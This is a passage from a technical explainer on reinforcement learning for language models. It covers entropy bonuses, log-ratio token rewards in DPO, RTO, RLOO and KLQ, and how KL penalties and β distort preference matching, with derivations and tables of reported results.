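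The difference between REPO and an entropy bonus is partly a matter of presentation. Petrenko and colleagues prove that another version of REPO is equivalent to an entropy bonus estimated from sampled tokens. This version needs less memory than an exact bonus, which requires the probabilities of the whole vocabulary at every position.

None of these methods preserves the original objective by design. Adjusting the clip changes only how quickly the policy moves, and $\pi^*$ remains a stationary point if the advantages are exact. Discarding selected tokens can bias the expected gradient at other policies, because ∇log π averages to zero only over all the tokens the policy might sample.

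### Whether higher entropy improves results

Several of these methods raised both entropy and accuracy. verl's *Recipe* (2025) lists the following averages over seven mathematics benchmarks from Cui and colleagues' work.

| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-32B |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 38.6 | 45.8 |
| GRPO with a higher upper clip | 38.8 | 47.2 |
| Clip-Cov | 40.4 | 50.3 |
| KL-Cov | 40.6 | 52.2 |

When GRPO's entropy had levelled off, KL-Cov's was more than ten times as high. Wang and colleagues also report that their better variant raised a 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model's average accuracy on 500 held-out problems from 52.95% to 61.92%. The share of those problems that the model solved at least once in eight attempts rose less, from 84.0% to 86.6%.

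The methods helped in these experiments, but they also change which tokens the policy learns from, so entropy may not be the cause of the improvement. The formula from Cui and colleagues doesn't show whether it is. With a and b fixed, the formula implies that performance rises as entropy falls, so raising entropy at any given moment would lower performance. An intervention that raises entropy helps only if it changes the curve relating entropy to performance.

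Petrenko and colleagues argue that entropy at the end of training matters less than entropy during it. They plot accuracy against the entropy accumulated up to each checkpoint and find a positive correlation, stronger on AppWorld than on mathematics. But accumulated entropy also grows with the number of training steps, so some correlation would appear even if entropy had no effect. In a second, more persuasive experiment, they took models trained on one task and continued training them on the other, with three random seeds. Models that had lost their entropy under GRPO learned the second task poorly, while those trained with DAPO or REPO kept exploring. Their best AppWorld scores (79% on the normal test and 71% on the harder one) nevertheless came from plain RLOO with the finer number format and no explicit entropy control.

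In other comparisons, entropy and accuracy don't consistently rise or fall together. *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026) compares several methods on models with 3 billion and 7 billion parameters, and finds that their ranking by accuracy doesn't match their ranking by entropy. GTPO drove entropy close to zero early in training but still scored 71.0% on the MATH500 benchmark with the larger model, compared with 77.2% for the best method. Clip-Cov had the best average accuracy at 3 billion parameters, but at 7 billion its MATH500 accuracy fell from 60.8% to 0.2% within 400 steps as its responses reached the length limit. The practical guide *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes some runs in which entropy stayed high while accuracy fluctuated, and others in which low entropy was productive. It recommends reading entropy alongside validation scores.

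The evidence that the bonus itself helps is weaker than the evidence for these alternatives. Shen found small average gains, and reports that Cui and colleagues saw no change in validation accuracy when they varied the size of the bonus. Çağatan and Akgün used a learned reward model and found that entropy rose in the runs that failed. If entropy rises after a developer adds a bonus, the bonus is active, but the developer still has to measure response quality separately.

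### Coefficients in current use

Open recipes for verifiable rewards commonly set the entropy coefficient to zero. *Rediscovering Entropy Regularization* (2025) reports that recent recipes often omit the bonus because its effect depends so strongly on the coefficient. A small coefficient fails to prevent entropy collapse, a large one can make entropy explode, and a slight change of model or dataset can make a helpful value harmful. Shen also lists GRPO and DAPO among the algorithms that don't use a bonus. Neither paper surveys RLHF with a learned reward model, so it is less certain how common a zero coefficient is there.

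Researchers who include a bonus mostly use coefficients well below the 0.01 that the PPO paper used for Atari. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Semantic and Token Entropy for LLM Reasoning* (2025) uses 0.001 in its runs with a bonus. Shen used a fixed 0.002 for the usual bonus with the two Qwen2.5-Math models. For the model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, AEnt's coefficient started at 0.0003 and could vary between 0.00004 and 0.001.

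Some recent work specifies a target entropy and lets the coefficient vary. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) tests an adaptive bonus with two thresholds, 0.2 and 0.3657. The second is the model's entropy before training, measured on responses to 1,000 prompts. *EntroPIC* (2025) criticises earlier bonuses for being sensitive to such settings and uses a feedback controller to hold entropy near a target.

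A value from a reasoning recipe may behave quite differently in RLHF, because its effect on the optimal policy depends on β.

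## Log-ratios as penalties and as learned token rewards

So far the log-ratio has been a penalty. Several methods use the same formula with the opposite sign, as a reward that marks which tokens were good. Whether this makes sense depends on which model the probabilities come from. In PPO they come from the policy being trained, so the log-ratio measures only how far that policy has moved from the reference model. If they come from the optimal policy, the log-ratio measures how much each token improved the response's prospects.

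### Credit at the optimum

The soft value V(s) of a partial response s is zero at the end, so we can work backwards from there. Choosing token v brings a reward r(s, v), which is zero except at the last token, and leads to a longer partial response s'. Write Q(s, v) = r(s, v) + V(s'). Finding the best next-token distribution is then the same problem as finding the best distribution over whole responses, with Q in place of the score, and it has the same solution:

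$$\pi^*(v\mid s)=\pi_{ref}(v\mid s)\,e^{(Q(s,v)-V(s))/\beta},\qquad V(s)=\beta\log\sum_v\pi_{ref}(v\mid s)\,e^{Q(s,v)/\beta}$$

Taking logarithms of the first formula gives

$$\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(v\mid s)}{\pi_{ref}(v\mid s)}=r(s,v)+V(s')-V(s)$$

The right-hand side is the token's reward plus the change in soft value. In the toy example with β = 1, the rounded values are as follows.

| Token | Reward | Soft value before | Soft value after | Log-ratio |
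|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.954 | 1.434 | 0.479 |
| B | 0 | 0.954 | 0 | −0.954 |
| c after A | 2 | 1.434 | 0 | 0.566 |
| d after A | 0 | 1.434 | 0 | −1.434 |

The log-ratios of A and c add up to 1.05, which is the score of 2 minus the starting soft value of 0.95. A gets credit even though the score is given only after c, because A makes "A c" possible. The token c gets 0.566 instead of 2 because a response that starts with A was already likely to score well.

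The half-trained policy gives different log-ratios, 0.182 for A and 0.470 for c. At the start of training every log-ratio is zero, even though A is already the better opening. If noise had pushed the policy towards B, the log-ratio of B would be positive.

*EP-GRPO* (2026) nevertheless uses the current policy's log-ratio as a signal for each token, and takes the direction from the advantage of the whole response. It justifies this with an identity in which the summed log-ratio up to a token equals a soft value. The identity is correct, but it holds for every policy, because the reward in it is the policy's own log-ratio. The half-trained policy is optimal for a reward of 0.652 for "A c" and −0.734 for "A d", a gap of 1.386, whereas the reward model's gap is 2. Its log-ratios therefore assign credit perfectly for those rewards, but not for the reward model's scores. If the outcome did not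 set the direction, adding the current log-ratio to the reward with weight β would cancel the KL penalty.

### Fitting the log-ratio to comparisons

Direct preference optimization (DPO) tries to obtain the optimal policy's log-ratio from human comparisons. At the optimum, a response's score equals β times its log-ratio plus β log Z(x). The second term is the same for every response to a prompt, so it cancels in the Bradley-Terry model. DPO therefore skips the reward model and trains the policy to minimise

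$$-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{ref}(y_w\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{ref}(y_l\mid x)}\right)$$

At the optimum in the toy example, the summed log-ratio is 1.05 for "A c" and −0.95 for "B c". The difference is 2, as the comparisons require.

This derivation treats a response as a single choice. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, repeated it token by token:

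1. Assume that each token has a reward, and that the probability of preferring one response depends on the difference between the two summed rewards.
2. Rearrange the identity above, so that each token's reward equals β times its log-ratio, plus the soft value before the token, minus the soft value after it.
3. Add these up over a response. The intermediate soft values cancel, leaving β times the response's log-ratio plus the soft value of the prompt.
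4. Both responses share the prompt, so its soft value cancels too. What remains is DPO's loss.

The argument holds only if both responses start from the same prompt and run to their end, where the soft value is zero, and if the policy is optimal for the token rewards. Rafailov and colleagues show that any token-level reward then differs from some policy's log-ratio only by potential-based shaping, so the two imply the same preferences and the same optimal policy. They conclude that DPO can learn the optimal policy for any token-level reward.

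The theorem doesn't make the learned split across tokens correct. People compare whole responses, so the data constrain only totals. Suppose the dataset compares "A c" with "B c" and nothing else, and people prefer "A c" 88% of the time. Two policies fit these comparisons equally well:

| Policy | Log-ratio of A | c after A | Log-ratio of B | c after B | Difference in totals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
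| Changes only the first token | 0.566 | 0 | −1.434 | 0 | 2 |
| Changes only the second token | 0 | 0.566 | 0 | −1.434 | 2 |

One assigns all the credit to the opening, the other to the ending. Comparisons that include "A d" and "B d" would determine the split. Once the totals of all four responses are known up to a constant, only one policy fits them, because next-token probabilities must sum to 1 in every context. Real prompts have far too many possible responses to compare them all, so the split depends on how the network generalises to responses that nobody compared and on whether training reached the optimum.

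Even a perfect fit would not recover the rewards people had in mind for individual tokens. Suppose they valued A at 1, c after A at 1, and d after A at −1. The totals and the log-ratios, 0.479 and 0.566, would be the same as before.

### How good the learned credit is

There is little direct evidence that DPO assigns credit sensibly. Rafailov and colleagues trained Pythia 2.8B on Reddit summaries. They took a correct summary of a post about a job interview and changed the salary offer from 38k to 250k and the entry-level position to a management one. The log-ratios changed at the altered words and barely changed elsewhere. They describe this as a qualitative observation that needs a larger study. The thesis *Towards Efficient and Effective Alignment of Large Language Models* (2025) examined a different pair of responses in the same way and found DPO's token rewards imprecise, but neither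 example shows how often DPO assigns credit correctly.

The tokens that receive the most credit can also change during training. *Se-DPO* (2026) ranked tokens by the size of their log-ratios at successive checkpoints of a DPO run. The ranking moved closer to that of the final checkpoint, but the overlap between the checkpoints' top 20% of tokens stayed limited.

Rafailov and colleagues also tested the log-ratio through search. The log-ratio includes the change in soft value, so searching for likely text under the optimal policy is equivalent to a search guided by both the reward and a value function. They used beam search, which extends several of the most likely partial responses in parallel. With five beams, the win rate against the preferred human summaries rose by 10–15%, as judged by GPT-4 on 256 prompts. With more beams, the summaries became much longer and the win rate fell, which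 the researchers interpreted as overoptimization. The gain at five beams suggests that the likelihoods carry useful information about how a response will turn out, but it doesn't show whether any single token gets the right credit.

*Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin et al., 2025) compared ordinary reward models with log-ratios trained on the same comparisons from the same six language models. The log-ratios ranked responses less accurately than the reward models after the researchers paraphrased or translated the responses, but they did as well or better on mathematics and code, which were new domains for both. Razin and colleagues attribute the weakness to how each model learns. An ordinary reward model scores a hidden representation of the whole text, which paraphrases tend to share, whereas raising a log-ratio raises the probability of particular tokens,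 which may leave a paraphrase's score unchanged or even lower it.

They also rule out the explanation that a log-ratio can identify good answers only if the model can generate them. They trained a 1-billion-parameter model to tell whether a route through a graph visits every point once and returns to its start. Its log-ratio was right on 99.3% of test comparisons, yet the model never produced a correct route. A margin of 2 at β = 1 requires at most a 7.4-fold rise in the probability of a correct answer, so a model that starts with a one-in-a-billion chance of generating that answer would still almost never generate it.

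These tests scored whole responses rather than individual tokens, but they still matter for using a fixed log-ratio as a reward in PPO, because the policy keeps producing new wording as it trains.

### Reinforced Token Optimization

Zhong and colleagues proposed such a reward in 2024. Their method, Reinforced Token Optimization (RTO), first trains a model $\pi_{dpo}$ with DPO and freezes it. PPO then trains a separate policy on

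$$r_t=\beta_1\log\frac{\pi_{dpo}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{ref}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}-\beta_2\log\frac{\pi(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{ref}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}+\mathbb{1}[t=T]\,\beta_3\,r(x,y)$$

The frozen model's log-ratio gives a reward for each token, and the policy's log-ratio penalizes the policy for moving away from the reference model. The score in the last term comes from a reward model with 1 billion parameters. The researchers include this score to stop responses from becoming extremely long or short.

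This reward does not add up to the penalised return of the original sequence objective, because the DPO term adds a second score. If DPO had recovered $\pi^*$ exactly in the toy example and all three coefficients were 1, the total would count people's preferences twice, and the optimal probability of "A c" would rise from 0.711 to 0.948.

The theoretical case for RTO is that token rewards can reduce the number of responses a learner has to try. With a vocabulary of A tokens and responses of H tokens, a learner that sees only a score for each whole response may need to try all $A^H$ of them. Zhong and colleagues assume that each token's reward is its log-probability under an ideal model, and that this model's most likely response has a probability of at least $A^{-\xi}$. A learner that sees the token rewards can drop an opening as soon as its probability falls below $A^{-\xi}$, since adding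 tokens cannot raise it. It needs at most about $A^{\xi+1}$ tries. With A = 2, H = 20 and ξ = 3, that is 16 tries instead of about a million.

The result assumes that the correct token rewards are given. RTO has to estimate them from comparisons of whole responses, which contain no more information than an ordinary reward model gets. A second theorem covers learning from such comparisons, with an error bound that shrinks as the dataset grows. But it assumes that the reward is linear in known features and that the learner computes the exact optimal policy. The practical version uses DPO and PPO instead.

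Zhong and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B on UltraFeedback, a large set of rated responses. They report win rates, judged by a language model, on AlpacaEval 2 (adjusted for length) and Arena-Hard (adjusted for style). The variants differ in where they put the DPO term.

| Method | Placement of the DPO term | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | none | 19.5 | 16.2 |
| RTO | every token | 27.0 | 20.3 |
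| Semi-RTO | end of each sentence | 23.8 | 19.0 |
| DDPO | last token | 21.1 | 13.1 |
| RS-PPO | every token, with the sum subtracted at the last | 27.5 | 19.2 |

DPO alone scored 17.4 and 13.2. The most informative comparison is between RTO and DDPO, which give each response the same total reward and differ only in where it arrives. Spreading the reward across tokens, as RTO does, raised the score by 5.9 points on one benchmark and 7.2 on the other.

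RS-PPO did about as well as RTO, although the DPO terms in its reward sum to zero over each response. These terms are a form of potential-based shaping, so they would change nothing if the advantages were exact. They can help when PPO uses generalized advantage estimation, because adding Φ(s') − Φ(s) to each reward produces the same advantage estimates as leaving the rewards unchanged and adding Φ to the value network's predictions. Here Φ is $\beta_1$ times the running sum of DPO's log-ratios. If DPO has found the optimum and $\beta_1$ matches its β, Φ equals the soft value of the partial response minus that of the prompt. In the toy example, this difference is 0.479 after A. RS-PPO therefore amounts to starting PPO with a value function taken from DPO. Pretraining the value network, as Yuan and colleagues did for long reasoning, might bring some of the same gain.

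The comparison with ordinary PPO is less controlled, because the reward model changed along with the placement of the reward. The PPO baseline optimised the score of an 8-billion-parameter reward model, while RTO and RS-PPO used the 1-billion-parameter one. PPO on the smaller model's score alone would have been the matching control for RS-PPO. Zhong and colleagues also report that RTO matched PPO with an eighth of the data, but RTO needs a DPO model as well.

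### The response as one action

Ahmadian and colleagues, who treat the whole response as one action, drew almost the opposite conclusion in the same year. They call the token-level log-ratios in PPO's reward "not meaningful", which agrees with the analysis above for the log-ratio of the policy in training. Their preferred algorithm is RLOO (short for REINFORCE leave-one-out). For k responses to a prompt, with penalised returns $R_i$, its update is

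$$\frac1k\sum_{i=1}^{k}\Big(R_i-\frac{1}{k-1}\sum_{j\ne i}R_j\Big)\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x)$$

Suppose the half-trained policy in the toy example writes each of the four responses once. Their penalised returns are 1.348 for "A c", 0.734 for "A d" and 0.223 for each of the other two. The return for "A d" exceeds the average of the other three by 0.136, so RLOO uses that sample to make d more likely after A, although d is the worse choice there. The return for "A c" exceeds the average of the other three by 0.955, and the resulting push towards c is large enough to outweigh the error. RLOO gets the direction right on average, but individual updates contain errors that token-level credit would avoid.

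They tested several algorithms on Reddit summaries and on Anthropic's dialogue dataset, using two models with about 7 billion parameters. GPT-4 compared the outputs with reference responses, giving these win rates:

| Method | Summaries (Pythia) | Dialogue (Pythia) | Dialogue (Llama) |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLOO, k = 4 | 77.9 | 43.7 | 64.1 |
| One action, moving-average baseline | 70.7 | 37.9 | 55.3 |
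| Token-level policy gradient | 70.4 | 36.4 | 52.3 |
| PPO | 67.6 | 29.2 | 32.0 |
| DPO | 66.6 | 39.0 | 61.9 |

The method in the third row credits each token with the return from that token on, using λ = 1, a learned baseline and no clipping. It trails the one-action method by 0.3 to 3.0 points, and the two also use different baselines. PPO trails the third-row method by 2.8 to 20.3 points, so most of its deficit against the one-action method comes from something other than treating tokens as actions. λ may be one cause, since the reward fell steadily as λ decreased from 1. RLOO scores higher still, and it uses several samples per prompt, which provide a better baseline.

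PPO's worst result also looks like a failed run. On the dialogue data with Llama, its responses averaged 16.5 tokens, against 39 for the token-level policy gradient and 61 for RLOO. A bias towards ending early, such as the one Yuan and colleagues later described, could explain the short responses. In Zhong and colleagues' experiments, PPO beat DPO on both benchmarks, while here it lost to DPO by 30 points on one task, so beating PPO means different things in the two papers.

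The one-action view has since become common practice, because GRPO also gives every token in a response the same advantage. *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) calls this a failure of credit assignment. Using the same advantage for every token makes updates noisier but does not by itself bias their average.

### Putting the penalty in the value function

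Brown and colleagues combine the policy's log-ratio with a value function instead of subtracting it from the reward. In their method, KL-regularised Q-learning (KLQ), the network's estimate of the value of a token is

$$Q_\theta(s,v)=\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(v\mid s)}{\pi_{ref}(v\mid s)}+V_\theta(s)$$

This relation holds at the optimum, and KLQ imposes it from the start. The policy begins as the supervised model, so every log-ratio starts at zero. Training then minimises the squared difference between $Q_\theta$ and a target built from later rewards and predictions. KLQ has no separate policy objective. Reducing the error in $Q_\theta$ changes the policy because the formula for $Q_\theta$ includes the policy's probabilities.

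For the half-trained policy, the exact values are 0.824 at the prompt and 1.407 after A. The formula gives A a Q of 0.182 + 0.824 = 1.006, so training should raise this estimate by 0.401 to match the value after A. For B, the estimate is −0.223 + 0.824 = 0.601 and the value after B is 0, so training should lower the estimate by 0.601. These errors are exactly the advantages that PPO would use. They are zero at the optimum, where A's Q of 0.479 + 0.954 = 1.434 (summed before rounding) equals the soft value after A.

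Brown and colleagues explain the agreement by proving that KLQ's updates match those of a modified PPO that replaces clipping with a KL penalty towards the previous policy and puts the penalty towards the reference model in the loss. The proof assumes that each update finds the exact minimum, which gradient steps on a large network only approximate.

In experiments with a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model, KLQ and PPO earned similar rewards at similar KL divergences on both summaries and dialogue. GPT-4o-mini preferred KLQ's responses at every penalty coefficient tested. However, each comparison used only 32 prompts, which leaves a standard error of six to nine percentage points, and the same prompts were reused for every coefficient. The methods also differed in more than where they applied the penalty, because the PPO baseline whitened its advantages and KLQ had no equivalent step. KLQ ran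 with settings that others had tuned for PPO, which may have lowered its performance. The results suggest that moving the penalty does no harm at this scale, but they are too noisy to show that it improves the text.

### Later tests on checkable answers

Work since 2025 has applied learned token rewards to mathematics and other problems with checkable answers. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) describes PRIME as giving each token a reward of $\beta\log(\pi_\phi/\pi_{ref})$, where $\pi_\phi$ is a separate model. Like RTO's frozen model, $\pi_\phi$ learns from judgments of whole responses, but it keeps training on new outcomes as the policy changes, so its training data includes the policy's new wording.

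Singh, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?*, measured how well token rewards assign credit within a response. They isolated the part of an update that reweighting whole responses could not produce, and compared its direction with an independent estimate of the accuracy gradient. A perfect match scores 1 and an unrelated direction scores 0. A Monte-Carlo reward, computed by restarting the model from several points in a solution and counting how often it reaches the right answer, scored 0.84. A log-ratio reward "in the style of PRIME" scored −0.01, no better than the Monte-Carlo reward with its values shuffled within each response.

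The log-ratio in this test was log π_θ − log π_ref, where π_θ is the paper's notation for the policy in training. In theory, we should expect a score near zero because, as with K2 in the loss, weighting each token by the policy's own log-ratio gives the token-level KL gradient on average, and this gradient points away from the reference model whether or not the answers are improving. The result is evidence against using the current policy's log-ratio to assign credit, but we can infer little from it about PRIME's separately trained model or RTO's frozen one.

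Accurate credit did not guarantee better training either. In one set of runs with equal numbers of updates, adding the Monte-Carlo reward at a low weight performed about as well as GRPO alone, while a high weight lowered accuracy by 12.4 points. In another set, adding the reward beat GRPO alone by 1.5 points after equal numbers of updates. But its extra samples made up 91% of all generated tokens, and at an equal token budget it finished 14.3 points behind. Singh and colleagues ran these tests without a KL penalty, so the results do not show how such rewards interact with one.

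A log-ratio from a frozen model avoids most of that computation, since scoring a response takes one pass through the model and no extra samples. Training the model still takes compute. Zhong and colleagues argue that a smaller value network and reward model offset this, but they compare efficiency by the number of training samples, not by compute.

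## Whether the sequence objective matches people's preferences

Even if training reaches $\pi^*$ exactly, $\pi^*$ may poorly reflect the comparisons people made. Whether it reflects them was the fourth test for a token-level reward, and it matters most for prompts on which people disagree. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a prompt that asks for a drink, with coffee and tea as possible answers. Suppose 70% of people prefer coffee. A policy that suggests coffee 99.98% of the time reflects which answer is more popular, but not by how much.

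Xiao and colleagues argue that the sequence objective distorts preferences in this way even when the reward model is perfect. Their argument has four steps:

1. The reward model's scores are exact Bradley-Terry scores.
2. On a matter of opinion, a fair policy gives each response a probability proportional to $e^{r(x,y)}$. Between coffee and tea, that means 70% and 30%. They call this preference matching.
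3. Suppose the objective is the expected reward plus a regulariser, a term that depends on the response's probability. The preference-matching policy is optimal for every possible reward only if the regulariser is $-\log\pi(y\mid x)$, plus terms that don't affect the optimum.
4. The KL penalty doesn't have this form, so RLHF with a KL penalty doesn't match preferences.

They ask for preference matching only on prompts that have no single correct answer. Even on those prompts, their claim about fairness is a value judgment, whereas their claim about the regulariser is a theorem. Most of the objections below concern the fairness claim.

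### Why the regulariser has to be −log π

For one prompt with k possible responses, let response i have reward $r_i$ and probability $\pi_i$, and let R be the unknown regulariser. The policy maximises

$$\sum_{i=1}^{k}\pi_i\big(r_i+R(\pi_i)\big)\qquad\text{subject to}\qquad\sum_{i=1}^{k}\pi_i=1$$

At the maximum, moving a little probability from one response to another gains nothing, so the derivative with respect to $\pi_i$ is the same for every response:

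$$r_i+R(\pi_i)+\pi_iR'(\pi_i)=\text{constant}$$

Preference matching requires $\pi_i$ to be proportional to $e^{r_i}$, which means that $r_i$ equals $\log\pi_i$ plus a constant. Substituting this gives an equation that no longer mentions the rewards. The same R has to work for all rewards, so the equation must hold at every probability π:

$$R(\pi)+\pi R'(\pi)=-\log\pi+\text{constant}$$

The left-hand side is the derivative of $\pi R(\pi)$. Integrating both sides and dividing by π gives

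$$R(\pi)=-\log\pi+C_1+\frac{C_2}{\pi}$$

The constant $C_1$ adds the same amount to every response, and the last term averages to $kC_2$ whatever the policy is, so neither affects which policy is optimal. The average of −log π is the sequence entropy, so preference matching requires an entropy bonus with a coefficient of exactly 1 and no KL penalty.

Xiao and colleagues then let the regulariser depend on the response as well as its probability, so that the theorem also covers the KL penalty. In this version, $C_2$ may differ between responses, but $C_1$ must be the same for all of them. The KL penalty contributes $-\beta\log\pi+\beta\log\pi_{ref}$, so it matches preferences only if β is 1 and the reference model gives every response the same probability, which no language model does.

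### What β and the reference model do to a majority

If the reference model is indifferent between coffee and tea, the optimal policy's odds are the people's odds raised to the power 1/β. A 70% majority has odds of 7 to 3, so at β = 0.1 the policy's odds are $(7/3)^{10}$, or about 4,800 to 1.

| β | If 51% prefer coffee | If 70% prefer coffee |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51% coffee, 49% tea | 70% coffee, 30% tea |
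| 0.1 | 60% coffee, 40% tea | 99.98% coffee, 0.02% tea |
| 0.05 | 69% coffee, 31% tea | tea about 4 times in 100 million |
| 0.01 | 98% coffee, 2% tea | tea less than once in $10^{36}$ |

Slocum and colleagues, who derive the same rule, put typical values of β between 0.01 and 0.1. They attribute the exaggerated majorities to the KL penalty. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead attributes them to maximising expected reward, which the penalty counteracts. The second account is more accurate, because without the penalty even a 51% majority would get every response. The model still answers "tea" only because of the penalty, which at the usual values of β is too weak to keep tea at its original share.

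Raising β to 1 restores the proportions only if the reference model gives tea and coffee equal probability. If it makes tea nine times as likely as coffee, the odds of coffee at β = 1 are 7/3 × 1/9, and a 70% majority for coffee becomes 21%. If it makes coffee nine times as likely, the same majority becomes 95%. A smaller β reduces the reference model's effect on a large majority, but the reference model can still reverse a small one. At β = 0.1, the reference model that favours tea turns a 51% majority for coffee into 14% and a 70% majority into 99.8%. So no single β removes both the exaggeration of majorities and the influence of the reference model.

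Real reference models often favor one response over another by far more than nine to one. Xiao and colleagues sampled two responses to each prompt and compared their probabilities under the reference model. For both Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B, one response was usually far more likely than the other, while the reward model's preferences were spread more evenly. They suspect length is the cause, because every additional token lowers a response's probability. If each token has a probability of about 0.37, a response with 20 more tokens is about 500 million times less likely.

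They also show that other measures of distance from the reference model, known as f-divergences, still multiply each response's weight by its reference probability. Stopping training early reduces the bias but can't remove it, because training still moves the policy toward the wrong target.

### Training on preference matching

Xiao and colleagues tested the pure entropy term with PPO on a dialogue dataset of 112,000 comparisons. OPT-1.3B stopped producing natural text, and its perplexity was 2,343.56, compared with about 7 under a KL penalty. Perplexity is the inverse of the typical token probability, so this is roughly equivalent to drawing each token at random from 2,300 candidates. Llama-2-7B did much better, with a perplexity of 7.15, compared with 5.48 under the KL penalty.

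They suggest that meaningless responses are the cause, because there are so many of them and the reward model may not score them properly. OPT's vocabulary has 50,272 tokens, so there are about $10^{47}$ strings of ten tokens. To make one good string more likely than all the others together, the reward model would have to score it about 108 points higher. The theorem is correct, but it requires accurate scores for text that no labeller has seen. Çağatan and Akgün encountered the same difficulty.

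As a remedy, Xiao and colleagues propose conditional preference matching, which reintroduces the reference model. The regulariser is −log π for responses whose reference probability is above a threshold, and the ordinary KL penalty with β = 1 for those below it. The response probabilities then match preferences among the responses above the threshold.

To measure success, they sampled two responses to each prompt, calculated how the policy splits its probability between them, and took the KL divergence of that split from the reward model's preference for the pair. The table compares KL-regularised training with the best threshold for each setting.

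| Model | β | Divergence from the reward model's preferences | Length in tokens | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 1 | 2.23 → 1.57 | 108 → 254 | 1.05 → 0.79 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.1 | 1.53 → 1.33 | 131 → 256 | 0.92 → 0.90 |
| OPT-1.3B | 1 | 1.17 → 0.89 | 89 → 241 | 1.84 → 1.57 |
| OPT-1.3B | 0.1 | 1.16 → 0.68 | 110 → 229 | 1.85 → 1.71 |

The paper's headline improvements, 29% for Llama and 41% for OPT, come from the first and last rows, which use different values of β. In these experiments β rescales the reward that the policy is supposed to match. At β = 0.1 the target is proportional to $e^{10r}$, so a policy that turned a 70% majority into 99.98% would count as a perfect match. The researchers justify this by saying that the rescaled reward may be closer to people's true preferences. At β = 1, where the target is the reward model's own preferences, the improvements are 29% and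 24% respectively. The KL-regularised policies in those two rows are a weak baseline because they had barely moved from the reference model, with reported divergences of 0.01 and 0.00.

Even the improved policies match the reward model's preferences poorly. If the reward model gives two responses preference probabilities of 70% and 30%, a policy that splits its probability evenly between them has a divergence of 0.09, and one that always produces the 30% response has a divergence of 1.20. An average of 1.57 therefore means that on many pairs the policy gave much more probability to a response that the reward model scored clearly lower.

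The longer responses and lower entropy are also surprising for a method built on an entropy bonus. Xiao and colleagues suggest that the method concentrates the policy on responses above the threshold. The way they applied the threshold may explain the length. They define it for whole responses and test values from 0.1 to 0.5, but a response of 100 tokens almost never has a probability that high. If the code tested whole responses, almost none would pass, and the results should be close to those of KL training. They are very different, so the code probably tests each token separately. Tokens with a high probability under the reference model would then carry no reference penalty, while under the ordinary KL penalty every extra token reduces a response's weight. That would favour long responses of predictable tokens. It would also mean that the theorem about matching whole responses doesn't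 apply to the policy they trained.

Their other measures were perplexity and KL divergence from the reference model. None of these shows whether people would like the responses better.

### The reference model as a prior

The reference model's influence looks like a bias only if the comparisons are meant to be the sole source of information. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) had already proposed treating the reference model as a prior instead. In Bayesian inference, the prior is how plausible each possibility was before the evidence, and multiplying it by the strength of the evidence gives the posterior. The formula for $\pi^*$ has this form, with $\pi_{ref}$ as the prior and $e^{r/\beta}$ as the evidence. On this reading, the 21% for coffee combines a prior that strongly favoured tea with evidence that moderately favoured coffee.

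They argue that a language model should produce a range of texts, which maximising reward alone would not achieve even with a perfect reward and perfect exploration. They also separate choosing a target distribution from finding a way to approximate it, two decisions that RLHF tends to merge. The target need not involve $e^{r/\beta}$. For example, to stop a chatbot from swearing, a developer could set the probability of every response that contains a curse to zero and keep the others in their original proportions.

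The reference model is useful as a prior partly because the same answer can be phrased in many ways. Preference matching assigns a probability to each string of tokens, not to each opinion. Suppose there are ten equally good ways to recommend coffee and only one to recommend tea, and people prefer any of the ten to the tea response by 70 to 30. Matching every string then gives coffee 70/73 of the responses, or about 96%. If the reference model splits its probability evenly between coffee and tea, the KL-regularised optimum at β = 1 gives coffee exactly 70%, however coffee's half is divided among the ten phrasings. The reference model also rules out most nonsense, which is why Xiao and colleagues had to reintroduce it.

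But the prior also reflects people's opinions, so multiplying it by the labellers' preferences can count the same taste twice. If the people who wrote the reference model's training text preferred coffee by 70 to 30, and the labellers did too, multiplying the two and normalizing gives coffee 84%.

The Bayesian reading doesn't justify a small β either. The odds from one comparison enter the formula once at β = 1 but are raised to the tenth power at β = 0.1, as if ten independent comparisons had all given the same odds. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that their view gives little guidance on choosing settings such as β.

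Whether that exaggeration is reasonable depends on why people disagree. If everyone would prefer coffee on reflection and 30% of the labels are mistakes, a policy should say coffee almost every time. Slocum and colleagues make this point about their dialogue data, in which raters disagreed 37% of the time and much of the disagreement may be random error. But if 30% of people really prefer tea, the same sharpening means the policy almost never gives their answer. The Bradley-Terry score is the same in both cases, so a developer can't determine which β is fair from the comparisons alone. Information about the labellers might help, such as whether the same person gives the same answer twice.

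It is also an open question whose preferences the policy should match. Korbak and colleagues note that RLHF studies recruited workers mostly from the United States and Southeast Asia. A policy that matched the reward model perfectly would reproduce that group's opinions.

### One best answer or a range of answers

Many users want the best answer rather than a sample of opinions. If 88% of labellers prefer a correct explanation to a wrong one, a preference-matching model choosing between the two would give the wrong one 12% of the time. Xiao and colleagues avoid this by exempting questions that have a correct answer. But the training objective applies the same regulariser to every prompt, so someone would have to sort the prompts to apply the exemption.

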